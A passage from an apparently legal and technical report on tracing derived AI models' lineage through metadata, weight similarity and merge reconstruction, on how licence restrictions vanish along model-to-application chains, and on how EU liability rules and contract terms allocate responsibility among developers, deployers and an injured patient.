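Derived models also tend to have less documentation than the models they came from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) built family trees from the metadata of 1.86 million models. They found that a parent's model card, the page describing the model, was on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of the derived models had cards whose wording suggested they were generated by software.

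The text of a model card can still help identify the parent model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) reports a test that did not use the structured metadata, on 2,055 pairs of derived models (mostly fine-tunes) and their known parents. A simple search of the card's text for model names produced candidates that included the correct parent in 54.3% of cases.

Software can also fill some of the gaps. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, 2026) studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for licence and type of modification were empty. They trained classifiers to predict the missing entries from each model's configuration file and tags, which raised the number of traceable chains of modifications from 31,795 to 131,788. A regulator could use such predictions to decide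 what to investigate, but they wouldn't prove that a particular company fine-tuned a particular model.

Even a complete record of a model's lineage may lead only to a username. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models and described a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage other developers' models. Among models less than a year old, those from users with no known affiliation accounted for 33.8% of downloads, a larger share than developers from any single country had.

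The patient doesn't need to trace any of this, because she can sue F. The missing records make it harder for F to recover its money from whoever caused the fault, and for an authority to find the provider of a dangerous model.

### Tracing a parent from the weights

An investigator can also compare the models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model stays close to its parent. Two models trained separately have almost unrelated weights, even if they share an architecture.

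Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples the numbers at the same positions in each model and calculates their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. A compressed copy of the open-weight model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. In a test on 15 published models, the tool picked the right parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among the candidates, and it raised no false alarms.

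It can also reconstruct many merges. If D merged C's model and another descendant of A's model with the usual formula, each merged parameter is a weighted sum:

merged = (1 − a − b) × A's + a × C's + b × the other parent's

The same equation holds for the sampled parameters, so the tool can look for the values of a and b that fit them best. The tool's estimates were within 0.011 of the true values for one merge with a published recipe. D would therefore find it hard to deny using C's model.

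The method can't detect distillation, which leaves no trace in the weights, and it may fail when someone deliberately disguises a model's origin. It sometimes fails to distinguish two closely related versions of a parent, which matters if only one of them had the fault. It also can't show who did the training, when, or on what data. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which presents a similar method, recommends combining such scores with release records and human review before drawing conclusions.

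In a 2025 dispute, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Alibaba's, the group's analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could repeat the comparison. In a lawsuit, a court-appointed expert could repeat it if the court can get the weights. F can't run the comparison itself because it has only API access.

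Developers could make a model easier to trace by building a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, into its weights. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that current watermarks for tracing a model's output can become undetectable after fine-tuning, merging or compression. Researchers are also working on cryptographic records that would prove how a developer trained a model without revealing the training data.

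### Licence terms that disappear

Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 links between parent and child models. The licence changed in 14.98% of them, mostly to looser terms. Google's Gemma licence, for example, restricts some uses and requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. When a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, that licence was most often Apache-2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions.

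More licence terms disappear when developers build models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) linked 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models to about 136,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from model to application, a permissive licence replaced more restrictive terms. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application and found that 62.3% contained at least one item with no declared licence. Licences with AI-specific use restrictions survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. The 2025 study put this figure at 0.4%, but it used a different sample.

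These studies compare licence labels and don't check whether developers follow the licences. An application's MIT label may cover only its own code, and its developer may still obey the model's licence. The 2026 sample also covers only popular models with declared training data. Still, if A had banned medical decision-making in its licence, F might well never have seen the ban. Even a label doesn't guarantee that F can read the terms. In the *Permissive-Washing* audit, only 4.2% of the models with permissive labels included the full licence text.

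### What contracts can and can't change

Companies can agree by contract on who pays, who supplies information and who helps with tests, but they generally can't choose their legal roles. If E meets the definition of a manufacturer, it remains one even if its terms state that "the customer is the manufacturer". Article 15 of the Product Liability Directive also prevents the companies from limiting by contract what they owe the patient.

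Article 25(1)(a) of the AI Act contains a partial exception for rebranded high-risk systems. If E sold F's assistant under E's brand, the two could agree that F keeps the provider's duties.

An authority should probably accept such an agreement. Companies can divide costs between themselves anyway, so the exception would add almost nothing if it concerned only money. The argument against accepting it is that, under Article 25(2), F stops being the provider once E's brand triggers the rule. Until the Commission or a court decides the question, E should be ready to answer to the authorities itself.

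Under Article 12(2) of the Directive, F can't recover money from C after paying the patient if F agreed with C to waive that right and C was a microenterprise or small enterprise when it placed its model on the market. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. Partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a ten-person subsidiary of a large group wouldn't qualify.

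The waiver protects C only from F. The patient can still sue C directly, so C would also need a promise from F to reimburse it. But F has no contract with C in this chain, and a waiver in F's contract with E wouldn't obviously protect C. It is also unclear whether a larger supplier can obtain a valid waiver. The limit to small companies suggests it can't, but the Directive otherwise leaves recourse to national law.

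### Common terms in licences and API contracts

| Term | Effect between the companies | Effect on authorities | Effect on the injured person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warranty disclaimer ("as is") | Can block or limit a claim over a faulty model, as far as national law allows | None | None |
| Use restriction | A breach can end the licence and lead to a claim for damages | Evidence of the intended purpose, if the sales material agrees with it | Doesn't bind her, but may help show which uses the maker expected |
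| Indemnity | One company reimburses the other for specified losses | None; the company with the duty still has to comply | None; she can sue any liable company |
| Ban on high-risk use | A customer who ignores it breaks the contract | Can release the vendor from the duty to help a new provider | No automatic defence |

Open-weight licences normally disclaim all warranties, since the developer earns nothing from the download. Under Apache-2.0, anyone who passes the model on may offer a warranty, but only on their own behalf, and must protect the original contributors from any resulting claims. If E promised hospitals a certain accuracy, E alone would have to honour that promise.

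Use restrictions have the most force when they are conditions of the copyright licence. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeal court treated the conditions of an open-source licence as enforceable under copyright law. But Jewitt and colleagues cite the scholars Henderson and Lemley, who argue that many restrictions in AI companies' separate terms of use are legally fragile. Neither kind of restriction gives A a complete defence against the patient, because a court judging whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. If A knows that companies routinely use its model in hospitals, a licence term banning that use is weak evidence that A couldn't have foreseen it. The same reasoning applies to a ban on high-risk use.

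An indemnity protects a company only within its limits, and only if the company that gave it can pay. Suppose E promises to cover F's losses but caps the amount at one year's fees, €40,000. If F pays the patient €600,000, it bears the remaining €560,000 itself unless it can recover money from C. API terms often do the reverse and require the customer to cover the vendor's losses from the customer's use. Under such terms, if the patient sued E for the full amount, E could try to recover all of it from F.

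These terms can undo the result that Hacker and Holweg consider fair. In one of their examples, a company adapts a general model into a chatbot that assesses applicants for car insurance, and the chatbot discriminates. If the original model produces the same bias, Hacker and Holweg would let the company recover from the original developer everything it pays. But a developer that gives its model away has normally disclaimed liability, and a large API vendor can insist on a low cap on its liability.

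F should therefore negotiate for information as well as money. Besides a fixed model version, it needs the names of the parent models, notice before any replacement, and access to the old version for testing after an accident.
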